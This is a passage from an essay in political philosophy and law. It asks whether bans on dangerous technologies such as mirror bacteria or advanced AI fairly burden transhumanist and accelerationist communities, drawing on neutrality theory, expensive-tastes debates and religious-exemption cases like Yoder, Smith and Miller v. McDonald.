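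Patten replies that the perfectionist's starting point is unfair to people who do not share it. Someone who prefers leisure to meaningful work would have fewer resources and opportunities in an economy designed to promote meaningful work, and would be worse off by her own standards. The same would be true of a transhumanist under institutions designed for natural lifespans. This is a good reply, but it assumes that people have an equal claim to pursue the conceptions of the good they actually hold, which the perfectionist disputes. For a security floor, it seems safer to require both tests. The authority should first show that the danger is a reason everyone can recognize, and then ask which limits that reason makes essential.

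Lister also cites Nozick's point that if a prohibition has an independent justification, affecting some people more than others does not by itself make it non-neutral. Laws against assault do more for the weak than for the strong, but people don't generally consider them biased. On this view, a well-founded ban on mirror bacteria is neutral, and its uneven burden does not count against it. The argument does not apply to a ban whose justification is in doubt.

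The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli goes further and argues that neutrality of justification, properly understood, is the better test. In one of her cases, a state treats every conception of the good equally because it believes God commands equality. The law passes Patten's test, neutrality of treatment, despite its religious motive. In *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, Patten replies that defenders of neutrality of justification usually look for the best reason a charitable observer could give for a law, which here is equality. He concedes that the religious motive is a little troubling, though not enough to abandon the law, and is willing to add a separate principle against such motives. The same reasoning would support a ban on a lethal organism even if legislators had passed it on religious grounds.

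In another case, the state favors a religion symbolically without affecting anyone's opportunities. Patten used to think of this as a kind of tax, since people of other faiths have to put up with a message of exclusion. Cordelli's objection persuaded him to add that the state also owes citizens something like fair access to its symbols. So a preamble declaring that human beings should remain as nature made them would wrong transhumanists, even if every clause of the ban that followed were necessary.

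Cordelli and Patten disagree about whether a state is neutral when it delivers humanitarian aid through a religious organization because that is the most effective way. Cordelli calls this neutral, while Patten thinks it may be a justified departure from neutrality. The same disagreement would arise if an authority let one well-contained laboratory continue research it had forbidden to the others. Patten's description is more useful here because it implies that the authority owes the other laboratories an explanation.

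### If the danger came from the farms

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed another test, neutrality of disposition. The state may accommodate one conception of the good life more than another as long as it would have done the same for the other had their situations been reversed. A technology ban passes if the authority would have been just as ready to ban a farming practice that was equally likely to kill outsiders. A similar comparison helps to expose a pretext, and a technology-centered community has good reason to demand this test.

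Patten objects that the test is too easy to pass. A state that established a church for the sake of social stability would pass if it would have chosen a different church had that one been better for stability. A soccer referee who favored whichever team was losing, to make the match more exciting, might also pass. Worse, an authority could pass while always placing the burden of public safety on the community with the fewest votes. It would treat the farmers just as badly if they had the fewest votes, but that does not help the accelerationists. The ban ought to pass this test, but passing does not show that the authority has divided the burden fairly.

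### Whether the burdened communities keep a claim

Denise Réaume's view is more favorable to technology-centered communities than Patten's. She defends neutrality of effect as a presumption, which gives way when satisfying it would burden other people too much. On her view, the accelerationists start with a claim against the ban because it sets back their way of life, but the danger to their neighbors defeats that claim. Patten tried out this view while writing his book and gave it up. He considers a racist who wants to receive public services in an all-white setting. Patten thinks the racist has no claim at all, rather than a claim that other considerations outweigh, because the limit on him is necessary to protect the equal citizenship of others.

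The accelerationist's position differs somewhat from the racist's, because she does not aim to put other people at risk and would be delighted if her technology were made safe. But if limiting her is necessary to keep other people alive, Patten's reasoning still implies that she has a fair opportunity without an exemption.

His other argument against Réaume concerns Hobby Lobby, an American company whose religious owners objected to paying for contraception in their employees' health coverage. If taxpayers had paid instead, the cost to each would have been tiny, so a presumption of equal effects might favor exempting the company. Patten replies that a fair opportunity includes bearing a fair share of the burdens of social cooperation, and that the company would be escaping its share. An accelerationist laboratory could similarly argue that exempting it alone would add very little to any one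 neighbor's risk. Patten would ask whether the laboratory was escaping a restraint that everyone else had accepted. This is harder to answer than in the company's case, because the farmers accepted a restraint that requires them to give up nothing. The laboratory's better argument is that it already makes nearly all of the sacrifice. That still doesn't give it a right to endanger the farmers, but it does make it harder to accuse the laboratory of free riding.

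De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*, rejects the idea that a state which benefits some conceptions of the good should provide something equivalent for others. If a town that builds football fields must also build a tennis court, people who dislike sports have to pay for both. He accepts that the town may charge them for football fields that reduce obesity effectively and efficiently, because governments have a duty to maintain a just and safe society. He would presumably accept a ban that prevented a catastrophe on the same grounds, without requiring the farmers to fund a substitute for the accelerationists' lost work. However, his argument concerns people who want an equal share of a benefit, while the accelerationists are objecting to a burden, and it is less obvious that the people the ban protects may leave them to bear it alone.

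## Whether communities must bear the cost of their own aims

The farmers never wanted a mirror cell, and they may wonder why they should help bear the loss of people who did. Liberal philosophers have offered two arguments for refusing. The first is that the accelerationists' aims conflict with justice, so nobody owes the accelerationists a chance to pursue them. The second is that people are responsible for what they want, and someone who wants a thing she cannot have should learn to want something else. If either argument succeeded, the technology-centered communities would have no fair complaint about their loss.

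### Aims that conflict with justice

A conception of the good is permissible if people can pursue it without violating the principles of justice. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that a just society discourages some conceptions because they conflict directly with justice, and some permissible ones because they win too few adherents once everyone is free to choose.

Patten also thinks the state has no reason at all to be neutral toward conceptions that reject other people's self-determination, or other values at least as important. Someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a conception would contradict himself by claiming a fair opportunity to live by his ideals while asking the state to deny others the same opportunity. Patten would also exclude a conception so worthless that its holders would be better off failing at it, even if they had nothing better to turn to. It is hard to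 argue that wanting to cure aging or understand cells is worthless in this sense, whatever the farmers think of the people who pursue those aims.

The charge of contradiction fits an accelerationist who wants machine intelligence to replace ordinary human life everywhere. Even if the change carried no risk of an accident, the farmers would lose the life they had chosen, because changing their lives is part of what she wants. But the charge does not fit an eighty-year-old transhumanist who hopes that advanced AI will cure aging. A safe cure would give her everything she wanted and leave her neighbors no worse off. The danger to them is a side effect of using advanced AI, the only means of finding a cure that anyone has thought of so far.

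We can therefore test an aim by asking whether, if a safe means existed, the aim would still require exposing people to risk without their agreement. A research group that wants to build a mirror cell probably passes, if it would be satisfied with a cell that could not live outside its dish. An accelerationist also passes if she would be content for intelligence to spread to other planets while the farmers went on as before. Members of the same community may get different results, because the test depends on what each of them wants.

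The old woman doesn't seem to belong in either of Rawls's categories, because her conception of the good has adherents and does not conflict with justice. Rawls says elsewhere that people must be able to carry out their plans of life without violating the principles of justice, and a plan includes its means. A plan to have someone launch superintelligence this decade, at serious risk to everyone, would fail that requirement, but she can give up the plan and keep the conception. Pilgrims are in the same position when a government stops them from traveling during an epidemic. Their religion is neither unjust nor dying out for lack of interest, but they cannot at present act on it without endangering others. This looks like a third category, and Rawls does not claim that his list is complete.

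The category matters when circumstances change. No change would give a slaveholder a claim to his way of life, but the pilgrims may set out as soon as the epidemic is over, and the authority would wrong them if it kept the roads closed because it disliked their shrine. The transhumanist's position is like the pilgrims'. The argument from permissibility shows that she may not go ahead now, but it does not rule out every complaint she might have. If she demanded the launch anyway, knowing what it might do to her neighbors, Patten's contradiction would apply to her demand, though still not to her hope of living longer.

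The comparison is weaker in one respect, because epidemics end, whereas there may never be a safe way to build the technology she is waiting for. Her aim would still not be unjust if it were impossible, but that distinction would then matter much less to her.

### Responsibility for ends

Rawls argues in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), that people can also lack a fair complaint when their aims are permissible. He imagines two people with equal incomes. One is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Philosophers call the wine drinker's tastes expensive because he needs more resources than other people to be equally satisfied. Equalizing satisfaction would require taking money from the bean eater and giving it to the wine drinker.

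Rawls thinks it would be unfair to compensate people for having expensive tastes. People have some part in forming their preferences, and those with cheap tastes have presumably adjusted theirs over the years to what they could expect to afford. They should not have to pay for others' lack of foresight or self-discipline. Compensating a lover of expensive wine on the ground that he cannot help his preferences would treat citizens as passive carriers of desires.

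He therefore divides responsibility between society and its members. Society maintains the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and provides a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals and associations then adjust their ends to the means they can expect. Wanting something more strongly does not give them a stronger claim to it. An accelerationist therefore does not strengthen her claim against the ban by saying that it takes away 90 percent of what she lives for. Likewise, the strength of her neighbors' revulsion at her ambitions is not a reason for a ban.

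The argument applies less well to a technology ban than to a taste for wine. Rawls asks people to adjust to their present and foreseeable situation, and a woman who organized her life around a technology before anyone knew it was dangerous did not lack foresight. (A transhumanist who had read Bostrom's 2003 essay had more warning, since Bostrom made the project conditional on global security.) She may still be able to adjust after the ban. It is reasonable to ask this of her at twenty-five, but at eighty she has little time to form a new plan of life.

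Her hope may also be more like a medical need than a taste. Rawls sets special medical needs aside as a difficult problem and assumes that everyone's physical and mental capacities lie within a normal range. He defines citizens' needs as what they require to live as free and equal members of society over a complete life. Kidney failure clearly creates a special medical need, but old age comes to everyone who lives long enough, so on this account the desire for a cure looks more like a taste. The transhumanist would answer that a disease is still a disease when everybody gets it. Rawls is right that claims of need require a public standard, but his standard seems to assume the ordinary human lifespan, which she disputes.

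A prohibition also differs from a high price. A wine drinker can spend less on food to buy a bottle, but an accelerationist can't save up for permission to build. Rawls holds that society must secure, among other things, free choice of occupation from a range of opportunities before it asks people to adjust their aims. A ban on one line of research probably leaves a chemist enough choice, but a ban on most of chemistry might not.

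The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion about expensive tastes in "What Is Equality?" (1981). He wanted to give people equal resources rather than equal satisfaction, and he measured the cost of one person's aims by what other people have to give up for them. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, explains that Dworkin would still compensate people for cravings they wish they did not have. A man may have a claim if he longs to be rid of his taste for champagne, but not if he is proud of it. A committed transhumanist does not want to lose her hope, so Dworkin would not compensate her for it. By his measure, the cost of her project, if it goes ahead, includes the risk of death it imposes on other people.

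### Barry on the same choices for everyone

The British political philosopher Brian Barry applied this reasoning to laws in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Patten cites him as a theorist who thinks that neutrality is a reason not to grant special accommodations to religions and cultures. Barry observes that nearly every law burdens some people more than others. A speed limit bothers only those who like to drive fast, and a ban on smoking in public places bothers only smokers. He concludes that a law's unequal impact is not in itself unfair.

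Barry holds that people have equal opportunities when the rules give them the same choices. A man whose religion forbids driving has the choice to drive and declines it, while a man whose disability prevents him from driving does not have that choice. By this reasoning, the farmers and the accelerationists have the same opportunities under the ban. Barry is also suspicious of exemptions. He argues that if the reason for a rule is strong, the rule should usually bind everybody, and if the authority can safely excuse some people, it may not need the rule at all. This seems right about mirror bacteria, since a group's sincerity would not make the organisms any safer.

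A speed limit, however, still lets drivers reach their destination, while a technology ban stops accelerationists from reaching their goal. Barry could rightly reply that a handgun ban may be fair even though it ends some people's hobby altogether, but people seldom live for a hobby. The fact that everyone has the same choices under a ban is not enough to determine how much justification the authority needs.

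In *Rethinking Multiculturalism* (2000), the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh disputes the claim that people with the same choices have the same opportunities. He argues that something is an opportunity for a person only if she has the capacity, knowledge and cultural disposition to use it. A Sikh boy cannot in practice attend a school that bans turbans, even if its admission rules allow him to.

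After a technology ban, everyone may still farm, teach or study harmless molecules. A transhumanist who sees these activities as ways to pass the time until she dies has lost more than the farmers have, although the law permits them the same things. Parekh's account explains why applying the ban to the farmers too does not make up for her loss. But in Parekh's example of the Sikh boy, the school could give him an opportunity other boys already have by changing a rule about headgear, while barely burdening them. Nobody may use the banned technology, and letting the transhumanist use it would endanger her neighbors. Parekh gives her a good reason to say that she has fewer opportunities, but does not give the farmers a reason to risk their lives to restore them.

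### Choosing an aim and choosing its price

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, gave a different reply to Dworkin in "Expensive Taste Rides Again" (2004). He argued that a person can be responsible for having a taste without being responsible for the fact that it is expensive.

Knight illustrates this with Steve and Harry, who have £10 each. A hamburger costs £2 and a steak costs £10. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from every hamburger, so his money buys him 50 units. Steve gets only 1 unit from a hamburger and 10 from a steak, so the most he can buy is 10 units. Steve used to have Harry's taste and deliberately cultivated his current one. But steaks also cost £2 when he did so, and he could not reasonably have predicted the rise, so it is not his fault that his taste is expensive.

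A ban puts a technology out of everyone's reach, as a high enough price would. A transhumanist may have chosen to put her hopes in AI, but she did not choose for it to be capable of killing her neighbors, and she may have committed herself before anyone knew that it was. If people must bear a loss only when they are responsible for what makes their aims hard to achieve, she has a complaint that Rawls's wine drinker lacks.

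Cohen also distinguishes brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that rest on a judgment that something is valuable. He thinks we cannot reasonably expect people to give up tastes of the second kind because they are expensive, since they would have to "accept an alienation from what is deep in them". So Cohen treats people's approval of their own tastes as a reason to compensate them, whereas Dworkin treats it as a reason not to. Most of the commitments that define technology-centered communities rest on judgments of value, such as the transhumanist belief that a long life is good.

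Cohen would deny help to members of these communities who gambled that their taste would stay inexpensive, and to those who welcome the expense. A laboratory that read the warnings and kept building, in the hope that the authority would never act, belongs to the first group. An accelerationist who liked the technology partly because it was dangerous belongs to the second, and has little basis for complaining about the danger.

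Knight doubts that Cohen can keep the two kinds of taste apart. Anyone who deliberately cultivates a taste does so for a reason, and that reason is itself a judgment of value. If Cohen compensates everyone who acted on such a judgment, he ends up close to equalizing welfare, which Dworkin had good reasons to reject. Knight suggests asking instead whether people's values might reduce their responsibility for what they choose. This seems more promising for a technology ban, because responsibility comes in degrees. A man who tried gene editing on a whim could easily have done something else, but a woman who is convinced that death from old age is a catastrophe could have done so only by acting against almost everything she believed.

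Even if Cohen is right, his argument gives the transhumanist a claim to compensation for what she loses under the ban, but no complaint against the ban itself. Steve may have a claim to some of Harry's money, but he may not rob the butcher. Similarly, a person who suffers from bad luck can ask others to share the loss, but it does not follow that she may expose them to a risk of death.

### Beliefs that nobody chose

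Describing beliefs as tastes may be misleading, because people cannot choose their beliefs. Someone who thinks that aging is a terrible evil cannot simply decide to stop thinking so. The political philosopher Peter Jones accepts this in "Bearing the Consequences of Belief" (1994), but holds that believers should normally bear the consequences of their beliefs, because otherwise those consequences would fall on people who do not share them.

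Jones separates the burdens that are part of a belief, such as a duty to fast, from those that arise when the belief meets social arrangements, such as losing a job because its hours clash with prayer. Believers have to bear the first kind themselves, but whether other people should help with the second is more debatable, especially when helping would burden them little.

A transhumanist's feeling that eighty years of life are too few is part of her belief, and nobody owes her compensation for it. The ban is a burden imposed on her from outside, but it exists because the technology is dangerous, not because the majority arranged the week around its own holy day. The farmers did not create that danger and cannot change it. If the authority lifted the ban, the farmers would have to bear a possibly fatal consequence of her belief.

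The same principle limits what the farmers can demand. If they were merely upset about living near people who hope to live for centuries, their distress would result from their own beliefs, and they would have to put up with it. But their wish not to die in someone else's accident does not depend on their view of the good life. Jones's principle therefore supports a ban on a lethal danger, but it would not support a ban on a harmless enhancement that the farmers found unnatural.

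### Combining a commitment with an ordinary life

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong has proposed a narrower claim that does not depend on whether people chose their aims. Cole's *When Does Balancing Justify Religious Exemptions?* restates an example that Quong gave in 2006. Jonah, an Orthodox Jew, wants to become a police officer, but officers must work some Saturdays and his religion forbids work on the Sabbath. Jeff, a liberal Protestant, has no objection to working Saturdays. Both may apply for the job, but only Jonah has to choose between it and his religion.

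Quong thinks exemptions can protect people's fair chance to combine their commitments with ordinary civic opportunities, such as a job or an education. According to Lippert-Rasmussen's *Immigrants, Multiculturalism, and Expensive Cultural Tastes* (2011), Quong holds that justice permits exemptions in many cases of cultural disadvantage and requires them when fair equality of opportunity is at stake.

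This approach works better for people who were not born into their commitments. In *Equality, Responsibility, and Culture*, a comment on Patten's book, Quong argues that Dworkin's theory gives no basis in justice for accommodating some people who end up worse off after voluntarily changing their religion or culture. E/acc dates from 2022, so its adult members are all converts. A theory that protected only the commitments people grew up with would exclude them, but Jonah's complaint would be just as strong if he had converted last year.

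The proposal does not help with the main restriction in a technology ban. Jonah wants both to keep the Sabbath, which is lawful, and to be a police officer. A transhumanist under a ban can already join the police, vote and send her children to school. She cannot use the forbidden technology, but other citizens do not have that opportunity either.

Quong's idea would protect her against rules that go further. If the authority made every nurse swear an oath renouncing life extension, or barred former members of accelerationist communities from all university posts, these people would have to choose between their convictions and work open to everyone else. Safety might justify keeping some of them out of particular laboratories, but not out of nursing or history departments.

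It is less clear whether a commitment has to be religious to qualify. Suppose one of Jonah's colleagues is a transhumanist who has to spend Saturdays at a clinic for a long trial of a lawful treatment for aging. If the police change the rota for Jonah but not for her, they need a better explanation than that his reason is religious and hers is not. Otherwise they are ranking one conception of the good above another.

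Lippert-Rasmussen raises the opposite worry, that there may be no way to limit compensation once cultural commitments qualify for it. Quong describes an opera lover named Dan who moves from a city, where opera is cheap for him, to a small town where nobody else likes it. Quong apparently agrees that justice does not entitle Dan to compensation. Lippert-Rasmussen finds no explanation in Quong's article of why cultural commitments are different. He also points out that people who stay have made a choice, just as people who move have. In a framework where anyone may change communities, every member could be said to have chosen the disadvantages of membership.

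His own view makes this less harsh than it sounds, because he thinks choices can justify inequality only between people who had equally good options. A healthy 25-year-old transhumanist and a farmer of the same age may well have had equally good options. A transhumanist whose illness will kill her before ordinary medicine can help did not have options as good as theirs.

*Equal treatment and exemptions* (2012) offers a way to distinguish Jonah from Dan. People can revise an expensive taste to suit the resources they expect to have, but the article argues that religious and cultural commitments are not tastes of that kind. This reasoning does not depend on belief in God. Much like Patten's account of special commitments, it would also cover a researcher who could not give up her question merely because pursuing it had become costly. It would not cover a man who could learn to enjoy whatever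 music his new town offers, or the many scientists who would be sorry to change fields but could do it.

Research communities might not want to be treated like churches in every respect. *Solving Religious Liberty* points out that some people think knowledge is what makes life valuable. If pursuing knowledge therefore counted as a religious activity, a government that may not promote religion could not promote knowledge either, and research communities might lose their grants. They can use Quong's argument, which concerns fair access to jobs and schools, without claiming to be religions.

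The transhumanist officer therefore has much the same claim to free Saturdays as Jonah, if missing the trial would mean betraying something she has built her life around. But if most of the force had such commitments, the police could not excuse them all, and she and Jonah would both have to work some Saturdays.

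## How courts treat general laws that burden a way of life

Judges have often had to decide whether a general law may take away something people have built their lives around. They ask whether a constitution, treaty or statute protects the activity and, if so, how good the government's reasons have to be, rather than applying the philosophers' tests of neutrality. Several of the cases they have decided resemble the accelerationists' dispute over a technology ban, in that the law names no community and most people barely notice it, but a few lose what matters most to them.

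### Religious ways of life in the United States

The Amish won the best-known of these cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, but three Amish fathers kept theirs at home after eighth grade because they believed that attending any high school was contrary to the Amish religion and way of life. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each. The Supreme Court held that the state's interest was not strong enough to override their religious claim. It reasoned that one or two fewer years of school would not harm the children's health, leave them unable to support themselves, or materially damage society.

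Chief Justice Burger limited the ruling, writing that "a way of life, however virtuous and admirable" could not block reasonable school laws if it rested on purely secular considerations. His example was Thoreau, whose retreat to Walden Pond he described as philosophical and personal rather than religious. So a research community that took its children out of school at fourteen to work in its laboratories would have lost, even if it had proved everything the Amish proved about their children's health and prospects.

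Religious claims became much harder to win after *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Alfred Smith and Galen Black had lost their jobs at an Oregon drug rehabilitation organization for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused them unemployment benefits, and the Supreme Court sided with the state, holding that religious belief does not excuse anyone from a neutral law that applies to everybody. Such a law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, as the Second Circuit explained in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). If a law that burdens religion is not neutral or not general, it must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve an interest of the highest order and be narrowly tailored to that interest.

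The Court thought that strict scrutiny of every law that burdened a religion would be "courting anarchy", and it listed compulsory vaccination among the duties people might then escape. It admitted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put small religions at a disadvantage, but considered this unavoidable in a democracy. The rule is close to the view that a law with a neutral justification is not objectionable because its burden is uneven. But the peyote users' defeat in court does not show that their complaint lacked merit. Congress evidently agreed with them, because in 1994 it gave members of Indian tribes the right to use peyote in traditional ceremonies.

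*Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993) shows how a law can fail to be general. When a Santería church, whose rites include animal sacrifice, announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida, the city council passed ordinances against killing animals in rituals. The council said it wanted to prevent cruelty and protect public health, but the ordinances did not restrict hunting, fishing, pest control or kosher slaughter, and the city showed no similar concern about how hunters and restaurants disposed of animal remains. The Court inferred from these gaps that the council's real target was Santería, applied strict scrutiny and struck the ordinances down.

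Later decisions have turned the inference into a rule that a law is not general if it treats comparable secular conduct better than religious conduct. The Second Circuit considers secular conduct comparable if it threatens the law's purpose at least as much as the religious conduct does. This is the legal counterpart of the philosophers' test for pretext.

Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 to counter the *Smith* decision. Under this statute, the federal government may substantially burden a person's religious practice only if it shows that burdening that particular person is the least restrictive way to further a compelling interest. *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) involved about 130 American members of a Brazilian church who drank a sacramental tea containing DMT, a hallucinogen that federal law prohibits. The government conceded that the prohibition burdened a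 sincere religious practice, but argued that the tea could harm the members and might reach recreational users. The trial judge found the evidence on both points evenly balanced. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, because the government had the burden of proof, the church could keep using the tea while the case continued. The government also argued that the drug laws could not work if they allowed exceptions, but the Court noted that they had allowed one for peyote for 35 years.

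It is reasonable for the government to lose when the evidence is evenly balanced and the people mainly at risk have chosen to drink the tea. With a lethal organism, it would be reckless to make the government prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not, but the statute does not have to be read that way. Preventing a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic is surely a compelling interest, and the government can prove that the chance exists without proving that the pandemic would happen. The statute also has courts consider the particular person seeking an exemption, but this helps claimants less here because a single exempt laboratory could cause a pandemic.

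### Why the hunters lost

Many rural people in Britain built their friendships, customs and sometimes their livelihoods around fox hunting. The Hunting Act 2004 made it a crime, with some exceptions, to hunt a wild mammal with dogs, and set a maximum fine of £5,000. Its challengers included Donald Summersgill, a professional huntsman who had hunted all his life and never had another job. The High Court expected the Act to have a substantial adverse effect on many rural lives, and judges at every stage accepted that hunting was a core part of some of the claimants' lives.

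The hunters relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires governments to respect private life and the home. In *R (on the application of Countryside Alliance and others) v Attorney General* (2007), the judges in the House of Lords all agreed that the article did not protect them. Lord Bingham reasoned mainly that hunting was a noisy, colorful public activity, far from the private sphere in which people expect to be left alone, and that hunters were not a distinctive group whose traditional culture was part of its identity, as the reindeer-herding Saami and the Gypsies were in earlier cases. Hunters came from many backgrounds and occupations, and had often presented this diversity as a strength. Lord Hope added that Parliament had singled out an activity rather than a kind of person.

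Lord Rodger was more sympathetic and thought Article 8 should protect whatever is integral to a person's identity, not only religion or intimate relationships. He mentioned Michael Ventris, an architect whose obsession with deciphering the ancient script Linear B shaped how he felt he had to live. He also asked whether Parliament could ban mountaineering without infringing the rights of people devoted to it. Rodger would have accepted the hunters' claim, except that a hunt is also a public spectacle, so its members are not pursuing only their own fulfillment.

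His reasoning would help some technology-centered communities more than others. A scientist absorbed in one problem for twenty years is much like Ventris. A transhumanist who wants to change her own body may have an even better claim, since Hope said the personal autonomy at issue in an earlier case concerned choices about one's own body and physical identity. Accelerationists have the weakest claim, because their aim of changing the world for everyone is far from private.

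Baroness Hale doubted that judges should extend Article 8 so far. She said there is no human right to be left alone to do as one likes. She argued that if courts define a right more broadly, they must also give legislatures more room to limit it. A right that covered every serious hobby would therefore probably offer only weak protection.

The hunters then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where seven judges unanimously declared it inadmissible in *Friend, the Countryside Alliance and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). The judges accepted that hunting was a core part of the applicants' lives, but not that a ban would threaten the essence of their identity. They also rejected the argument that the ban destroyed freedom of assembly, because hunts could still meet and follow an artificial scent. The hunters had called this an inferior and unrealistic alternative.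 Bingham had sided with them on this point, reasoning that the right to assemble is worth little to people who assemble only to do what the law forbids. A group that exists to build a mirror cell could expect the Strasbourg judges to find that a ban did not destroy its freedom of assembly, because its members could still meet to study something else.

The hunters also received no compensation. The European Court of Human Rights distinguished between taking people's property, which normally requires payment, and controlling how they use it, which normally does not. It left Parliament wide discretion to decide which losses to compensate.

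Gaps in coverage counted against Hialeah's ordinances in court but not against Britain's Hunting Act, which allowed people to hunt rats and rabbits with dogs and did not cover shooting or fishing. The hunters argued that this inconsistency undermined the moral reason for the Act. Bingham replied that Parliament had dealt with cruelty to animals one problem at a time for nearly two hundred years. The results differed partly because the American judges were protecting a religion from hostility, while the British judges had found no comparable right to protect.

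The hunters put no human outsiders in danger. The ban was meant to reduce animal suffering, and it rested on the moral view that people should not cause such suffering for sport. Lord Brown thought this was enough to justify a slight interference with property, but would not have been enough if Article 8 had applied. The case should therefore worry technology-centered communities even when their activities carry no risk of catastrophe, because a majority that merely found those activities offensive might be able to ban some of them. Still, majority disapproval is not always sufficient, since Lord Bingham cited cases in which the Strasbourg court had condemned laws against sex between men. A transhumanist could cite the same cases against a ban on harmless changes to her own body.

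### When other people could be hurt

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill. He appealed his $5 fine, arguing that the order violated his liberty. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the fine because a community may protect itself against an epidemic that threatens its members. But the Court warned that judges might step in if officials acted arbitrarily, went beyond what safety reasonably required, or insisted on vaccinating someone whose health made it dangerous.

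The Amish later raised a religious objection to vaccination in *Miller v. McDonald*. New York had exempted religious objectors from its school vaccination law since 1966. In 2018 and 2019 the state was at the center of the worst American measles outbreak in more than 25 years, and New York City officials traced 44 cases to one child who had a religious exemption. The legislature abolished the religious exemption in 2019 but kept the medical one. Three Amish schools kept admitting unvaccinated children, and the state fined them a total of $118,000. The Amish said that the fines would close their schools, and that homeschooling was no substitute because learning in a group was vital to their children's spiritual development.

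The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against them in March 2025. In December the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the judges to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a new decision that let religious parents withdraw young children from lessons using certain storybooks. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, notes that the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions, and calls the order's signal "difficult to ignore". But the Second Circuit ruled against them again on June 30, 2026.

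*Mahmoud* had established that strict scrutiny applies even to a neutral and general law if it imposes the same kind of burden as the law in *Yoder*, namely substantial interference with a child's religious development. The Amish argued that vaccination was a greater burden than a storybook, because parents can counter a storybook's message at home but cannot undo an injection. The judges replied that a heavier burden is not necessarily the same kind of burden, and that New York was not trying to change what Amish children believed. They also quoted another appeals court's observation that neither *Yoder* nor *Mahmoud* involved a need for some people to protect everyone's health.

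By this reasoning, an authority would have to meet the stricter standard to make a religious community's schools teach that nobody should live past a natural age, but not to close the community's laboratory, even if the members cared more about the laboratory than about the lessons.

The Amish also argued that their few children, living in remote places, added far less to the risk than all the children in the state with medical exemptions. The judges refused to compare the groups this way. They thought New York could consider the combined risk from religious exemptions in general, and that it had particular reason to worry about schools where almost nobody had been vaccinated. Measles, whooping cough and other diseases had also spread in some Amish communities despite their isolation. In an archipelago of communities, many might ask for an exemption because they live on a remote island. Distance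 may be a good argument if it contains the danger, but it would not contain a pathogen that visitors or birds could carry.

The ruling is weaker support for a ban on a technology whose danger is still hypothetical. Measles had already made people ill, and the Amish conceded that vaccination reduces disease. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the case for banning one has to rest on what biologists expect it to do. Other courts may also still disagree about vaccination. A week after the ruling, the California Attorney General cited it in a letter to a different appeals court, which had not yet decided *Royce v. Bonta* (*Citation of Supplemental Authority*, 2026).

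### The Raelians and the right to clone

Of these religious groups, the Raelians most resemble a technology-centered community. Their founder, a French former journalist who calls himself Rael, says that an extraterrestrial he met in 1973 gave him a mandate to clone human beings. WWRN's *Prophet Puts Creepy in Cloning, Scientists Complain* reproduces a press report that quotes him calling cloning "the key to eternal life". In 1997 he founded a company, Clonaid, to provide cloning.

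On March 28, 2001, while Congress was considering a ban on human cloning, Rael testified before a House subcommittee. He said that blocking his plans would be like stopping the development of antibiotics, blood transfusions or vaccines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Propose Human Cloning Ban, Alien Order Notwithstanding*. Palmer, in *The Rael Deal*, reports that he also said Clonaid planned to clone a dead baby in the near future. In written testimony for the same hearing, Randolfe Wicker, founder of Clone Rights United Front, described cloning as part of every American's right to religious liberty and the Raelian movement as a legitimate religion, though he also accused the movement of behaving fraudulently (Wicker, 2001, *Issues Raised by Human Cloning Research*). The Washington Post (2001) reported that testimony from Clonaid's chemist and from a scientist with a separate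 cloning project strengthened House members' belief that the country needed a ban.

The House passed a ban that summer but the Senate did not, so the Raelians never had a federal prohibition to challenge. The bill defined cloning as the asexual reproduction of a new human organism genetically identical to another, as quoted in Hamilton College's *Allow Specific Cell Cloning, BIO Urges Senate Hearing* (2001). This definition does not mention religion and covers fertility doctors as well as Raelians, so under *Smith* the ban would probably have needed only a rational basis. The Raelians might have claimed that Congress was hostile to them, but in *Miller* the judges refused to attribute a few legislators' remarks to the whole legislature.

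They would have had a better chance under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, unless Congress had expressly excluded the ban from it. The government would then have needed a compelling interest, and in 2001 the safety of the cloned child would probably have qualified. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. If cloning had later become as safe as ordinary conception, the government would have had to rely on ideas about human dignity, which are much harder to defend as compelling to people who do not share them.

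In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a dispute involving the Raelians and cloning, though the case was about posters. The Swiss city of Neuchâtel had refused to let the movement put up posters with its web address, partly because the movement's website linked to Clonaid's. The court found, by nine votes to eight, that the refusal did not violate freedom of expression.

The Raelians show how a religion can come to need a technology, but not how a court would treat a technology that threatened thousands of strangers, because cloning endangers only the child and the woman who carries it. If a religion required its members to keep a lethal virus, *Jacobson* and *Miller* would be better guides, and the religion would almost certainly lose in court.

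### Whether religion deserves more protection

In these cases, religious claims fare better than secular ones, and both weaken as the danger to outsiders grows. Courts let the Amish keep teenagers out of high school, but not keep unvaccinated children together in a classroom. The peyote users were an exception, because they lost although they endangered hardly anybody. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered, because the judges applied different laws in different countries and decades. But a secular community that endangers outsiders has neither advantage, and most technology-centered communities would be in this position under a security floor.

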